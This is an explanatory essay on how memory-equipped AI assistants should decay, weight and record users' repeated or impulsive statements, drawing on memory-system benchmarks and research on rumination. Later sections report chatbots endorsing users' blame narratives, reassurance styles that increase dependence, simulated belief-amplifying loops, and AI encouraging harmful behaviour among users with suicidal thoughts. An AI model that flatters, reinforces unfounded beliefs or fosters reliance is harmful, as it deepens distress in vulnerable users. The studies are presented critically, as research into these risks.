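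Sometimes users say that they have been drinking or haven't slept for two days. Otherwise the assistant must guess their state from their writing, and it can make two kinds of mistake. If it misses a mood, the estimate jumps to 6 when it should have reached 3.6. If it sees a mood that isn't there, it gives a weight of one tenth instead of one half to the words of someone who has thought carefully about leaving.

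Designers can avoid mood detection by counting how many separate weeks a preference appears in, instead of how many messages, which requires only message dates. This gives some protection against mistaking a single bad week for a lasting preference, but it also delays recognizing a real decision.

Detecting a passing state creates a privacy problem. A user might want their late-night messages to fade because they don't want a record of how they were at their worst. But to give those messages the right weight, the assistant would have to register that the user was exhausted, drunk or in despair, which is more sensitive than a wish to change jobs. It could keep only the weight and discard the reason. A user who later checked the assistant's notes would then see that it had taken them less seriously that night, but they couldn't find out why or correct the mistake if they had been sober.

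## How stored statements fade

An assistant that can't tell whether the user was exhausted at 1:40 a.m. can still give every note less weight as it gets older. If the wish to resign was passing, the note loses influence without anyone having to judge the user's mood. The update weight *K* sets how far a statement moves the estimate when the user makes it, while decay sets how long the statement keeps affecting the estimate. The rate of decay is hard to choose because the assistant doesn't know how quickly the wish will fade.

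### Half-lives and longer tails

The simplest rule is exponential decay, in which a note loses the same fraction of its weight every day. If *h* is the half-life in days, the weight after *t* days is

*w*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*) = e^(−*λt*), with *λ* = ln 2 / *h*

| Half-life | After 1 day | After 7 days | After 30 days | After 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 50% | 0.8% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
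| 7 days | 91% | 50% | 5% | 0.01% |
| 90 days | 99% | 95% | 79% | 50% |

With a one-day half-life, less than 1% of the note's weight remains after a week. That suits a user who just had one bad shift, but if they really had decided to leave, the assistant would by then give that decision almost no weight. With a 90-day half-life, about 95% remains after a week, so a passing outburst still affects the assistant's advice almost as much as it did on the night.

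Human memory may offer a better curve. Some psychologists had described forgetting with an exponential formula, *P* = *A*e^(−*bT*), where *T* is the time since learning. In *Reflections of the Environment in Memory* (1991), Anderson and Schooler reasoned that if memory exists to keep information available when someone is likely to need it, forgetting should follow the rate at which people stop needing things. They examined the New York Times, parents' speech and email, and found that the chance of needing an item again depended on how recently, how often and in what pattern it had appeared. That chance fell with time as a power function, *P* = *AT*^(−*b*), and human recall follows the same relationships.

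A power function falls quickly at first and then ever more slowly. For example, if a note's weight after *t* days is *w*(*t*) = 1/(1 + *t*), it starts at 100% and halves in the first day, as it would with a one-day half-life. But the next halving takes two days and the one after that four, so 12.5% remains after a week and 3% after a month.

Such a curve suits an assistant that doesn't know which kind of wish it has heard. For example, if half of late-night wishes had a half-life of one day and half had a half-life of 90 days, the chance that a user still held a randomly chosen wish would be about 75% after a day, 48% after a week and 40% after a month. No single half-life produces this pattern. The chance drops steeply and then levels off because nearly all the wishes that survive the first week are the lasting kind.

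The analogy is imperfect, though, because *Reflections of the Environment in Memory* is about how likely people are to need information, not whether it is still true. An assistant may need a note about resigning whenever work comes up, even if the user no longer wants to resign.

### When retrieval resets the clock

Many systems measure a note's age from the last time the assistant used it, so that

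*w* = 2^(−(*t* − *t*ₗₐₛₜ)/*h*)

where *t*ₗₐₛₜ is the day of the last retrieval. The idea goes back at least to two early designs. Generative Agents (2023), a simulated village whose characters ran on a language model, ranked memories partly by the time since their last retrieval. MemoryBank, which appeared soon afterwards, borrowed from the psychology of learning. Its formula was *w* = e^(−*t*/*S*), and each recall set *t* back to zero and added 1 to the strength *S*, which started at 1. Gu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *FSFM*, a framework from China Mobile, still count exponential decay from the last reinforcement.

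Restoring a stored item to full weight each time it is retrieved makes sense for vocabulary flashcards, but it can keep a note about a user's wishes from ever fading. Suppose the note "wants to resign" has a one-day half-life and the user asks about work every night. Each question retrieves the note and restores it to full weight, so it never falls below half. If it were not retrieved for 30 days, it would keep only about a billionth of its weight.

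The user may not have repeated the wish in all that time. They may have asked about a spreadsheet, and the assistant's own search counted as evidence that the old statement still mattered. MemoryBank's rule makes the problem worse, because after ten recalls the note fades eleven times more slowly than at first. If a rule adds a full point of weight at each retrieval instead of resetting the clock, nightly retrieval raises a note with a one-day half-life to twice its original weight, and one with a seven-day half-life to more than ten times.

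Mem0's *Agent Memory Staleness* describes an optional setting in the company's memory service for developers that multiplies a note's relevance score by up to 1.5 if the assistant used the note recently and by as little as 0.3 if it has not been used for a while. The setting is off by default and deletes nothing. In the company's demonstration with eight notes, a search about a penicillin allergy ranked the allergy first with the setting off. With the setting on, and after repeated retrieval of trivia about the discovery of penicillin, the trivia came first and the allergy dropped out of the top five.

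One remedy is to restart the clock only when the user states the wish again. This breaks the loop, although a user who states it seven times in one bad week would still renew the note seven times.

Lowering a note's weight also doesn't necessarily reduce its influence. In a system that uses weights only for ranking, a faded note can still reach the prompt if nothing else in the store concerns work. The model then reads "User wants to resign", just as it would have on the first day, with no sign that the note now has 5% of its original weight.

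### A lifespan for each fact

An assistant should forget a user's lunch order sooner than their profession. *Some Memories Must Fade* (Vijayvargiya and Lokesh, 2026) presents a system from Samsung Research America that sets a lifespan for each fact. The system stores facts by slightly changing the numbers in a small add-on to a language model, rather than by keeping written notes.

The add-on has 32 columns, and each kind of fact occupies a pair of them. When a new fact arrives, a separate small network, the controller, decides whether to record it, how strongly, and for how long. Between events, the system multiplies every number in a column by

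e^(−Δ*t*/*τ*)

where Δ*t* is the number of days since the previous event and the controller picks *τ* from 25, 100, 400, 1,600 and 20,000 days. The half-life is about 0.69*τ*, so these lifespans correspond to half-lives between 17 days and 38 years.

How long a statement stays readable also depends on its starting strength, so a weakly stored lunch order can become unreadable in less than seventeen days. The researchers trained a second add-on to answer "Unknown" when the trace of a fact is too weak. A trace that starts at *s* times the minimum readable strength becomes unreadable after *τ* ln *s* days. With *τ* = 25, a trace that starts 20% above the minimum lasts about five days, and one that starts at three times the minimum lasts about 27.

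To test the system, Vijayvargiya and Lokesh had a language model generate 909 user histories, each covering two to four years, and sorted the facts in them into five classes.

| Class | Share of facts | How long a fact holds | Typical case | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 26% | 90 to 3,650 days | A profession | 0.40 |
| Routine | 42% | 2 to 21 days, but keeps recurring | A regular habit | 0.76 |
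| Contested | 20% | Until the next revision | A current project | 0.56 |
| Transient | 7% | 1 to 10 days | Today's lunch | 0.44 |
| One-shot | 4% | 15 to 90 days | A single mention that matters for some weeks | 0.65 |

When asked about a fact, the system had to give the current value if the fact still held and answer "Unknown" if it had expired. The table shows scores for 15 histories left out of the controller's training.

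Averaged over the five classes, the system scored 0.56, compared with 0.50 for a retrieval system with written notes and a language model of the same size. The best method from continual learning, the study of how to teach models new things without erasing old ones, scored 0.42. That method recalled 82% of the values that still held but never detected that one had expired.

The retrieval system scored 0.55 once the researchers had trained the part that manages its notes, which makes the lead over written notes less impressive. Giving the system each fact's true lifespan raised the score to 0.64, or 0.82 with a much larger model. The larger model scored only 0.53 when it had to estimate the lifespans itself. Knowing how long a fact would last therefore mattered more than where the system stored it.

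A wish that lasts one night would probably be classed as transient. When the correct response to a question about a transient fact was "Unknown", the Samsung system still gave an answer about two-thirds of the time. It also recalled only 34% of stable facts while they still held. Both kinds of fact share the same columns, so a profession can take on the short lifespan of a lunch order that arrives later. When the researchers let each column keep the longest lifespan it had ever received, recall of stable facts improved by about 13 points, but the system almost stopped forgetting transient ones.

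It is hard to set a statement's lifespan from its content alone. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh estimate that content can explain at most 36% of the variation in how stable a fact is (*R*² = 0.36), and their trained predictor explained 22%. Most of the rest depends on the person, since a job may be permanent for one user and change every year for another. The controller therefore also uses the user's history.

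The 36% partly reflects how the researchers built the data. They deliberately made simulated users differ and replaced details with labels, so that "apple" became "FRUIT_4". Real messages contain reasons and a tone, which may help. Still, giving every "wants to resign" note the same fixed lifespan would be hard to justify.

The system avoids the renewal problem because answering a question leaves the stored facts unchanged, but repeated statements strengthen them. The model could almost never retrieve a fact after one light recording, but after five it retrieved the fact at least 93% of the time. Five complaints about work in one week could therefore leave a memory that a single complaint wouldn't.

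### Half-lives by subject

Mullick and Tüzün (2026), in *Fortunate Recall*, take a simpler approach and set the half-life by subject. Their system sorts written notes into ten categories plus "other". Facts about identity and relationships have a half-life of 19 days, projects 12, preferences 6 and logistics 4. The resignation message could belong in several of these. Going by half-life alone, the choice makes a large difference after two weeks:

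| Reading of the message | Category | Half-life | Weight after two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's job is changing | Identity | 19 days | 60% |
| The user is working on leaving | Projects | 12 days | 45% |
| The user has a letter to send tomorrow | Logistics | 4 days | 9% |

The system can also divide a note between categories. One that is 30% identity and 70% logistics gets a half-life of about eight days.

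These figures, including the 19-day half-life for facts such as nationality, aren't estimates of how long anything stays true. In an earlier version, identity facts faded so much more slowly than everything else that they filled 64% of the top five places whatever the user asked, so Mullick and Tüzün narrowed the range. For ten of the eleven categories, multiplying or dividing the decay rate by up to four barely changed which notes the system retrieved.

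Mood has no category of its own. If a user is frustrated about a deadline, the system files the message under obligations and marks it as emotional. The mark temporarily increases the weight of that category, and the increase then fades quickly. Written as a formula, with invented numbers, a note's weight might be

*w*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/19) × (1 + 0.5 × 2^(−*t*))

An upset message about the user's job would then start at 1.5 and a calm one at 1. A week later, both would be at about 0.78.

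Giving an emotional statement temporary extra weight is a reasonable way to respond to someone who is upset tonight. But it treats only the emotion as passing. Once the extra weight is gone, the assistant gives "wants to resign" the same weight as if the user had said it calmly. To discount the impulse, the assistant would have to make the wish itself fade faster.

To test Fortunate Recall, Mullick and Tüzün built LifecycleBench, which has 516 questions about 40 simulated people over 18 months. Each answer depends on whether a fact is current, replaced, expired or withdrawn. The notes that Fortunate Recall retrieved passed on 76.9% of the questions, compared with 61% for Mem0's default product. A language model answering from each system's notes was fully correct on 31.2% of the questions with Fortunate Recall and 18.6% with Mem0.

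A version of the system without categories kept three general rules: newer values replace older ones on the same point, dated events expire, and statements the user has taken back stop counting. It gave about as many correct answers as the full system, but it made unsupported claims on 24% of the questions instead of 12%. The categories seem to have helped mainly by making the model more cautious.

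Even the general rules can cause wrong answers. On BEAM, a benchmark by other researchers, the full system answered 131 of 280 questions correctly, while Mem0 answered 92. The system got 135 right when its rules for replacement, expiry and decay were turned off. Most of the losses that Mullick and Tüzün traced came from the replacement rule, which had grouped separate facts together and switched off the current one.

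The software had particular difficulty with withdrawn statements. In 40 cases, a simulated user explicitly took something back, as a real user might by writing "forget what I said about resigning." The software detected 19 of these withdrawals and cleanly suppressed the original statement in only two cases.

### Recording the change itself

Age and relevance alone can't determine whether one statement replaces another. Mullick and Tüzün prove this with two notes. One is 30 days old and has a similarity of 0.96 to the user's question, and the other is a day old and has a similarity of 0.94. The assistant should use the newer note if both describe the user's favourite food, but the older one if the newer note is about catering for an office party. A rule based only on age and similarity must rank the notes the same way in both cases, so it gets one case wrong.

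In *What Should an Agent Forget?*, Li and Li (2026) give a similar example. A user who wants to learn Python considers a course and rejects it, but still wants to learn Python. A user who says "I'm done with this job" may likewise be rejecting a manager or a shift pattern, and still plan to finish the qualification.

Li and Li's system, RD-Forget, resolves this without decay by keeping every original statement and selecting which ones to use when a question arrives. It uses only the current employer to answer a question about where the user works, but retrieves earlier ones when asked about past jobs. When Li and Li let replaced facts compete with current ones, accuracy fell by 23 to 33 percentage points on three sets of questions.

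This separation would let the assistant leave the resignation message out of advice about a training course and still find it when the user asks, "Have I felt like this before?" But the store keeps everything, so deletion requests and any legal limits on storage need a separate rule.

*TransMem* goes further and records the change itself as a separate fact. Each record contains the old preference, the new one, the type of change, the reason for it and the date it took effect. If the user explained that their department was closing, the record might show that they had planned to stay until spring but, as of 3 June, wanted to leave because of the closure.

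Before the system creates such a record, a message that fits an existing topic but introduces something new goes into a waiting area. Once enough of these messages have accumulated, a language model compares them with older facts to look for a real change. A single message at 1:40 a.m. would therefore not replace the spring plan, although the system would still store the message as an ordinary memory.

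On PersonaMem, a benchmark of changing preferences, *TransMem* beat the next-best memory system by 1.8 to 4.8 percentage points, depending on the model and the length of the history. These gains are useful, but the waiting area counts messages rather than days, so several complaints on one night could fill it as easily as complaints spread over two months. The record must also include a reason for the change, and a user acting on impulse may not have given one. The model may then supply a plausible reason, which would make the change look more deliberate than it was.

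### Scoring what an assistant failed to forget

Most memory tests check whether an answer contains the right facts and don't penalise it for also using outdated ones. Memora, the benchmark in *From Recall to Forgetting*, does. Let *p* be the fraction of relevant current facts that an answer uses, *a* the fraction of outdated facts that it correctly leaves out, and *q* the share of all the checks that concern outdated facts. The forgetting-aware score is

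max(0, *p* − *q*(1 − *a*))

Suppose a good answer about a training course uses four current facts and ignores an old wish to resign. An answer that also uses the wish has *p* = 1, *a* = 0 and *q* = 1/5, so it scores 0.8 instead of 1. The penalty depends on the number of outdated facts, not on how much damage they do. Advice to skip the course because the user is leaving anyway would also score 0.8 if it mentioned the four current facts.

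The researchers tested four language models and six memory systems on simulated conversations with ten professionals, covering a week, a month or a quarter. Out of a combined 300 points across three tasks, the memory systems lost an average of 18.2 to outdated facts over a week and 29.5 over a quarter. They relied more on information they should have dropped as the amount they stored grew.

For language models that read the conversations directly, the average loss instead fell from 32.6 points to 17.8. The longer histories exceeded the amount of text these models could read, so they missed current and outdated facts alike rather than becoming better at forgetting.

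Outdated facts did the most harm to recommendations. In a sample of 25 failed recommendations by the best memory system, 16 resulted from a preference it should have forgotten. One simulated user had moved from non-fiction to contemporary fiction, but the system suggested a historical biography.

Memora's simulated users express each change of mind in conversation, so a system has at least one message to learn from. *From Recall to Forgetting* acknowledges that real users are harder to track because they often change their minds without saying so. For example, someone who no longer wants to resign after a good night's sleep has little reason to tell the assistant.

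### Where age misleads

A user's silence about an old statement is the main argument for letting it decay, but silence can also mean that the preference is settled, since people seldom repeat what they take for granted. A user might say once, in their first week with an assistant, that they would never work for a tobacco company. With a 90-day half-life, that statement would have 0.4% of its weight two years later, even though the user still felt the same. Koren's results with film ratings support this, since his predictions were best when old ratings kept their full weight.

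Designers can exempt some notes from fading. Mem0 recommends leaving its decay setting off when a store mainly holds facts like allergies and legal commitments. But values are harder to identify than allergies, because "I would never work for them" may be a lifelong principle or a reaction to that morning's news.

Some wishes recur at the same time each year. A shop worker may want to quit every December and be content by February. With a 90-day half-life, a note stored in December has 25% of its weight in June, when it is least relevant, and 6% the following December, when it would be most useful. Mullick and Tüzün prove that no rule under which weight only falls with age can represent something that becomes more relevant as a date approaches. Their own system lets the weight of an appointment or deadline rise until the day arrives. This would work for the user's exam in spring, but a yearly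 low mood has no scheduled date, and the assistant would need at least two Decembers to notice the pattern.

No half-life works well for an impulse that returns every month. Suppose a user tells the assistant every month that they want to resign, and the assistant adds up the weights of those statements. With a one-day half-life, the total after each new message is barely above 1, so the tenth message looks like the first. With a 90-day half-life, the total climbs towards 4.8, which looks like growing determination even if the user changes their mind by the next morning every time. If the assistant had kept the dates of the messages, they would reveal the monthly cycle.

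## Why a repeated thought is not an endorsed one

The user who wants to resign every month may be getting closer to a decision, or may be repeating the same thought without getting anywhere. Psychologists have studied the second pattern since the 1980s, mostly in people with depression, and their findings give an assistant good reason not to treat a repeated thought as a commitment.

### Dwelling on a low mood

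In 1987, the psychologist Susan Nolen-Hoeksema proposed what is now called response styles theory, which holds that how people respond to a low mood helps explain whether it passes or turns into depression. Some people do something absorbing until they feel better. Others ruminate, thinking about how tired and sad they are and what caused it, without acting on it. According to the theory, rumination deepens the mood because it brings unhappy memories to mind, makes problems harder to solve and keeps people from doing things that might cheer them up.

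Lyubomirsky, Caldwell and Nolen-Hoeksema (1998) tested the claim about memory in four studies. Students spent eight minutes thinking either about themselves and their feelings or about neutral things, such as clouds forming in the sky. Among students who were already feeling low, those who had thought about themselves later recalled more negative events, or said that such events happened to them more often. A user who has spent an hour going over one bad shift may remember other bad shifts more easily than good ones. "I've always hated this job" would then be sincere but based on a skewed sample of memories.

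Longitudinal studies suggest that rumination also matters outside the laboratory. Shortly before the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake in California, Nolen-Hoeksema and Jannay Morrow had measured how students responded to low moods. *Psychometric properties of the 10-item ruminative response scale in Chinese university students* recounts that those who tended to ruminate were more likely to be depressed after the earthquake.

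A meta-analysis in *Cross‐Cultural Influences on the Association Between Rumination and Psychopathology* found a correlation of 0.50 between rumination and depressive symptoms, so they share about a quarter of their variation. The correlation alone can't establish which causes which, since depressed people have more to brood about. The earthquake study is more informative because it measured rumination first. *Rethinking Rumination* (2008), a review by Nolen-Hoeksema and two colleagues, concludes that rumination predicts who will become depressed more consistently than it predicts how long the depression will last.

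People who ruminate often think it helps them. Lyubomirsky and Tkach (2003) report in *The Consequences of Dysphoric Rumination* that many expect to gain insight by looking inward when they feel low, but that two decades of studies challenge this expectation. An assistant therefore can't determine whether these conversations are helping a user work things out just by asking them at 1:40 a.m.

### What repetition is evidence of

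Clinical definitions of repetitive negative thinking, which includes rumination and worry, describe it as passive or hard to control. A person may have a thought every night and wish they didn't, much like Frankfurt's unwilling addict. In that case, how often they voice the thought is better evidence of how often they have it than of whether they endorse it.

Repetition may still mean that something is wrong. The psychologists Leonard Martin and Abraham Tesser argued that people keep ruminating about a goal until they reach it or give it up. On this view, a nightly complaint about work is good evidence that something about work matters to the user. It is much weaker evidence that they want to resign, because a different manager or fewer night shifts might also end the complaints.

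More repetition can even count against a settled wish. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users who would stand by their wish to resign mention it four times a month on average, because they spend other evenings on applications. Users who ruminate but wouldn't stand by the wish mention it eight times. If the mentions come at random, then *n* of them in a month multiply the odds in favour of the settled wish by

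(4/8)ⁿ × e^(8 − 4)

Four mentions multiply the odds by 3.4, but eight divide them by 4.7. Beyond about six, the complaints point towards rumination.

Nobody has measured whether people who ruminate repeat a thought more often than people with settled wishes, and the reverse could easily be true. The two groups also overlap, since people can ruminate for months about a job they would be right to leave. But an assistant that grows more confident in a wish with every mention assumes that people with settled wishes repeat themselves most, and the clinical research does not support that.

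### "Why me?" and "What next?"

Repetitive thinking isn't always harmful. Watkins (2008), in *Constructive and Unconstructive Repetitive Thought*, reviews studies in which it preceded depression and anxiety, but also others in which it helped people plan or recover from upsetting events or from depression itself. The harmful kind combines negative content with an abstract style, according to *Dysregulation in level of goal and action identification across psychological disorders*. For example, "Why does this always happen to me?" is abstract, and no answer to it would tell the user what to do. A more concrete question, which the user could answer, is "What did my manager actually say, and what could I say back?"

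Edward Watkins and Michelle Moulds tested this difference in 2005. They had depressed patients think about themselves in either an abstract or a concrete way, and then gave them social problems to solve. Those who had thought concretely solved the problems better.

Questionnaires show a similar contrast. *Assessing Repetitive Negative Thinking Using Categorical and Transdiagnostic Approaches* quotes results in which abstract, analytical thinking correlated with depression at 0.44 and concrete thinking at −0.18. The second correlation is weak, accounting for about 3% of the variation. The abstract thinking scale also includes the item "My thinking tends to get stuck in a rut", so it partly measures repetition itself.

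The best evidence that people can change a habit of repetitive negative thinking comes from therapy trials. Stenzel, Keller and colleagues (2025), in *Efficacy of cognitive behavioral therapy in treating repetitive negative thinking*, combined 55 randomised trials with 4,970 participants. Cognitive behavioural therapy reduced such thinking by 0.67 standard deviations compared with control groups. Treatments that explicitly targeted it reduced it by 0.99, and less specific ones by 0.56.

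The advantage of targeted treatment is less certain than these figures suggest, because it comes mostly from comparing separate trials. Earlier meta-analyses, which defined targeted treatment more broadly, found no significant difference. For depression, the targeted treatments did slightly worse, at 0.53 against 0.63. In a meta-analysis of young people, treatments aimed at the process of repeated thinking had an effect of 0.85, compared with 0.13 for those aimed at the content of negative thoughts.

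In a small trial of 42 patients who still had symptoms after treatment for depression, Watkins and colleagues (2011) found that 62% of those given rumination-focused therapy recovered fully, compared with 21% of those who received only their usual care. Maurice Topper and colleagues (2017) offered preventive training to 251 young people who worried or ruminated a lot. About 15% of them were depressed a year later, compared with 32% of those on a waiting list. Cook, Mostazir and Watkins (2019), in *Reducing Stress and Preventing Depression (RESPOND)*, tested a guided online version with British students. The risk of depression was about a third lower among those who received it, but the difference could have been due to chance.

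### Talking it over and letting it out

Rumination can involve two people. Amanda Rose introduced the term co-rumination in 2002 for friends who discuss the same problems again and again, speculate about them, dwell on the bad feelings and encourage each other to continue. She found that these friendships were closer than others, but the friends had more symptoms of depression and anxiety. A follow-up study of 813 children and teenagers (Rose, Carlson and Waller, 2007) found that co-rumination predicted closer friendships six months later and, among girls only, more of these symptoms.

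Co-rumination doesn't harm everyone. *Co-rumination buffers the link between social anxiety and depressive symptoms* reports a benefit for some young adolescents, as its title indicates. Most of this research also concerns teenagers and their friends. But the combination of closeness and distress matters for assistants because companies often measure whether users like a conversation and come back, and co-rumination would score well on both.

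Sophie Kjærvik and Brad Bushman reviewed 154 studies with 10,189 participants in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Anger Management Activities That Increase or Decrease Arousal* (2024). Activities that calm the body, such as deep breathing and meditation, reduced anger and aggression by 0.63 standard deviations. Activities that excite the body, such as hitting a bag or running, had almost no effect on average (0.02), although many people believe they must let anger out to get rid of it.

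The review sorted activities by how they affect the body, so it doesn't directly test typing a complaint to an assistant, which might calm one person and agitate another. An earlier experiment by Bushman (2002) is more relevant because it varied what people were thinking about. He arranged for 600 students to be insulted, then had some of them hit a punching bag. Those who hit it while thinking about the person who had insulted them ended up angrier than those who hit it while thinking about getting fit, and than those who sat quietly for a few minutes instead.

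### How bad memories lose their force

Bad feelings about a remembered event usually fade faster than good ones, which psychologists call the fading affect bias. Richard Walker, Rodney Vogl and Charles Thompson (1997) asked people to record events in a diary and rate how pleasant they were, then to rate them again after three months, a year or four and a half years. People still remembered the events, but their feelings about them had faded, and the unpleasant feelings had faded more.

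It is unclear whether an assistant should always avoid bringing up an old grievance in case it interrupts this process. John Skowronski and colleagues (2004) found that the bias was stronger for events people had often told others about, so returning to a bad memory in conversation may help it fade. But Walker and colleagues (2003) found that the bias was weaker in people with mild symptoms of depression, so the users most likely to complain every night may be those whose bad memories fade least on their own.

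Software that brings back past entries has helped some people. Ellen Isaacs and colleagues (2013) built Echo, a phone application in which people recorded daily experiences and later looked back on them. In three trials, 44 users made more than 12,000 recordings and reflections, and their wellbeing improved on four psychological measures.

But Echo's users had chosen to look back, and they saw their own words. Facebook's "Year in Review" gave people no such choice in 2014, when it showed the web designer Eric Meyer a picture of his daughter, who had died that year. Assistants with memory can also bring up the past when the user hasn't chosen to look back. They may also show the user a paraphrase, such as "wants to resign", which leaves out whatever made the event easier to live with afterwards.

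Timing adds to the concern, because an assistant that retrieves notes by relevance will tend to find the old grievances when the user is complaining about work again. In the experiments by Lyubomirsky and colleagues, rumination brought unhappy memories to mind, whereas here the software would supply them.

This last step is an inference. The fading is well established, and so is the effect of low mood on what people recall, but the Echo trials didn't test whether an unrequested reminder from an assistant slows the fading. An experiment could test this by having an assistant mention past complaints to a random half of its users, then asking all of them some weeks later how much the events still bothered them.

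### Assistants as listeners

Recent studies of chatbots support parts of this worry. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6 about 3,000 Reddit posts, half from venting forums and half from advice forums. They scored how much each reply soothed the writer, offered another way to see the situation, and endorsed the writer's account of who or what was to blame. Replies to venting posts endorsed that account more than replies to advice posts did, by 0.31 standard deviations, or 0.23 after adjusting for differences between the posts, such as how negative they were.

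The model also endorsed writers' accounts more, and questioned them less, when the researchers told it to act as a close friend. Telling it to act as a therapist had the opposite effect. Ordinary raters found the friend and the therapist about equally helpful, and noticed only 60% of the endorsements that two clinically trained raters both identified. So users who rate their nightly conversations highly may not notice that the assistant keeps agreeing with them. But Chi and colleagues looked only at first replies and didn't measure how anyone felt afterwards.

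In *How emotional response styles of generative AI companions shape adaptive emotion regulation*, Wang (2026) randomly assigned 380 adults in Guangzhou to one of two versions of a chatbot after they had described an upsetting event. One version reassured them and told them they could always come back, while the other helped them reinterpret the event and pick something to do about it. Both reduced bad feelings by about the same amount.

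When participants later faced a new setback without the chatbot, those who had used the second version recovered more, by about 0.28 points on a seven-point scale. Those who had received reassurance felt a greater need for the AI, by a full point, partly because the reassuring chatbot had encouraged them to return. Since both versions had brought equal relief, feeling better after a conversation doesn't distinguish the two kinds of help.

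In a more encouraging study, *User Perceptions of an LLM-Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal of Stress* (Bhattacharjee, Suh and colleagues, 2026), 100 employees of a technology company talked through a source of stress with a chatbot designed to help them see it differently. By the end of the conversation, their messages were less negative and expressed less stress. But someone who complains every night may feel the same improvement each time and still start again the next evening.

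Simulations suggest that assistants respond poorly when a problem keeps coming back. In *Remembering Is Not Enough*, Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026) based simulated users on the donated chat histories of 22 people and had each simulated user complete 60 sessions with an assistant that had memory. Each user had a crisis halfway through and, in some versions, brought it up again later.

When users returned upset and then broke off, 18% of the assistant's advice pushed longer-term steps they weren't ready for, compared with 10% for users who were clearly recovering. After an anxiety crisis, by contrast, 26% of its advice to users who were ready to move on was still meant to calm them, compared with 12% in ordinary parts of the same conversations.

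Perhaps more tellingly, 67% of sessions lacked support that clinicians expected, even when users brought up their anxiety again. Most often, the assistant failed to follow up or to suggest a plan. A conversation that soothes the user but never reaches a next step is very close to rumination. The study used simulated users and one mid-sized open model, so the percentages may not apply to ChatGPT or Claude.

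### When the assistant agrees a little more each time

Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Technological folie à deux*, describe how a user and a chatbot could strengthen each other's beliefs. The title refers to a psychiatric condition in which two people come to share a delusion. A user voices a suspicion, the chatbot agrees, and the user repeats it more confidently, so the chatbot may agree again with the stronger version. People who quickly form strong beliefs from little evidence, as some do in psychosis, may be especially vulnerable to this.

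To illustrate the process, the researchers ran more than 300 simulated ten-turn conversations about a troubling event at work. GPT-4o-mini played both the user, with varying levels of paranoia, and the chatbot, with styles ranging from suspicious to curious. Paranoia on either side increased paranoia on the other. But no people took part, and the researchers had instructed some of the chatbots to be suspicious. They call many aspects of their account speculative and say that nobody knows how common the process is.

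In *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed people who said they had lost touch with reality after intense chatbot use. Because the study included only people who reported this experience, it can describe the experience in detail but can't establish how often it happens or whether the chatbot caused it.

Memory could extend the loop across conversations. Suppose the user says one night that their manager is trying to push them out, and the assistant agrees and stores "User's manager is trying to force them out". The assistant would then start the next conversation treating the suspicion as fact. Dohnány and colleagues mention that memory may make chatbots seem more like companions, but their simulations didn't include a memory store, so this extension is untested.

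### What users with suicidal thoughts report

Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, surveyed 202 American adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for emotional support. Just over half reported suicidal thoughts in the past year. More than half of all participants said they often used AI as an outlet for ongoing concerns, and 62% used it partly because they didn't want to burden or worry another person.

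Participants with suicidal thoughts reported about as much benefit as the others, but more harm. Their reliance on AI was 0.47 standard deviations higher, and they scored 0.57 higher for encountering an AI that encouraged harmful behaviour, discouraged them from talking to people or reinforced an unfounded belief.

People who used AI more often for support were no more likely to report such behaviour (a correlation of 0.07, which could be chance), which is surprising if the belief-amplification account is right. Frequent venting doesn't seem to be enough to produce it. The survey was taken only once, so it can't show whether AI made people worse or people in more distress had different conversations with it.

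One participant complained that ChatGPT often forgot what they had told it, and that they then felt worse. Another said their chatbot repeated its earlier answers instead of continuing where they had left off. An assistant that forgets every late-night message may therefore also encourage rumination, because the user has to retell the whole story each night and hears the same opening advice.

### The case for remembering a recurring problem

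Processing distress can help people recover. *Social Daydreaming and Adjustment* cites several studies in which emotional processing and reflection after a stressful event predicted good adjustment. Writing may help too. In *Effects of Reappraisal and Self-Compassion Expressive Writing on Emotion Regulation* (Jacques and Alves, 2025), 66 students wrote about negative events while either reinterpreting them or being kind to themselves. In both groups, heart rate fell by 0.63 standard deviations, and difficulty in identifying feelings fell by 0.55. Because both groups wrote, some of the change might have come from sitting quietly.

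Users often say that conversations with chatbots do the same for them. The German Foundation for Depression and Suicide Prevention's *One in three younger people with depression uses AI* reports that 85% of users with a history of depression found them helpful. A parent in *GPT-Powered Chatbot-Based Positive Psychology Intervention for Well-Being Among Parents of Children* said that chatting a little helped to "pull myself back up". Co-rumination also feels supportive, so these users' impressions may be mistaken, but an assistant that treated every complaint as rumination would fail people like them.

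An assistant that keeps nothing also can't notice patterns in a user's complaints, and some patterns point to a cause that somebody could fix. If the user complains after every double shift, the problem may be the rota. If they complain every night, whatever happened that day, they may have depression, which a doctor can treat. *ES-MemEval* (2026) tested language models and found that they needed explicit long-term memory to personalise emotional support and to avoid making things up about the user.

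### What to write down

Rumination-focused therapists face a similar problem, since their clients could fill every session with the same complaint. According to *A parallel-group randomized controlled trial of a culturally adapted, rumination-focused cognitive-behavioral therapy*, these therapists concentrate on what triggers the rumination and what follows from it, rather than on each thought. Clients track their own triggers and early warning signs, and practise alternatives such as thinking concretely. An assistant could likewise record what triggers a user's nightly complaint and what follows from it, rather than each repetition.

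| What to record | Example | What it helps to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| Date, hour and the user's own words | 3 June, 1:40 a.m.: "I'm done with this job" | One bad week from several months |
| What happened beforehand | Second double shift that week | A cause at work from a mood that comes regardless |
| What the user was asking | How to write a resignation letter | Planning from asking "Why me?" |
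| What happened afterwards | Didn't send the letter; asked the rota manager for fewer nights | Progress from repetition |
| Who raised the subject | The user | The user's own return to it from the assistant's reminder |

The last row keeps the assistant from counting a complaint it prompted as new evidence. The row on what happened afterwards will often be the hardest to fill in. The assistant could ask the user or leave it blank, but it shouldn't guess.

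*FTA-Mem* stores fact, time and affect, and this record adds the trigger and the outcome. The record leaves out summaries such as "hates their job" and labels such as "ruminates", which would be an amateur diagnosis.

On a calm afternoon, the assistant could then say, "You've written about leaving on four nights since April, each time after a double shift. Would it help to look at the rota, at other jobs, or neither?" This concrete question leaves the decision with the user and gives them a chance to say that the shifts have nothing to do with it.

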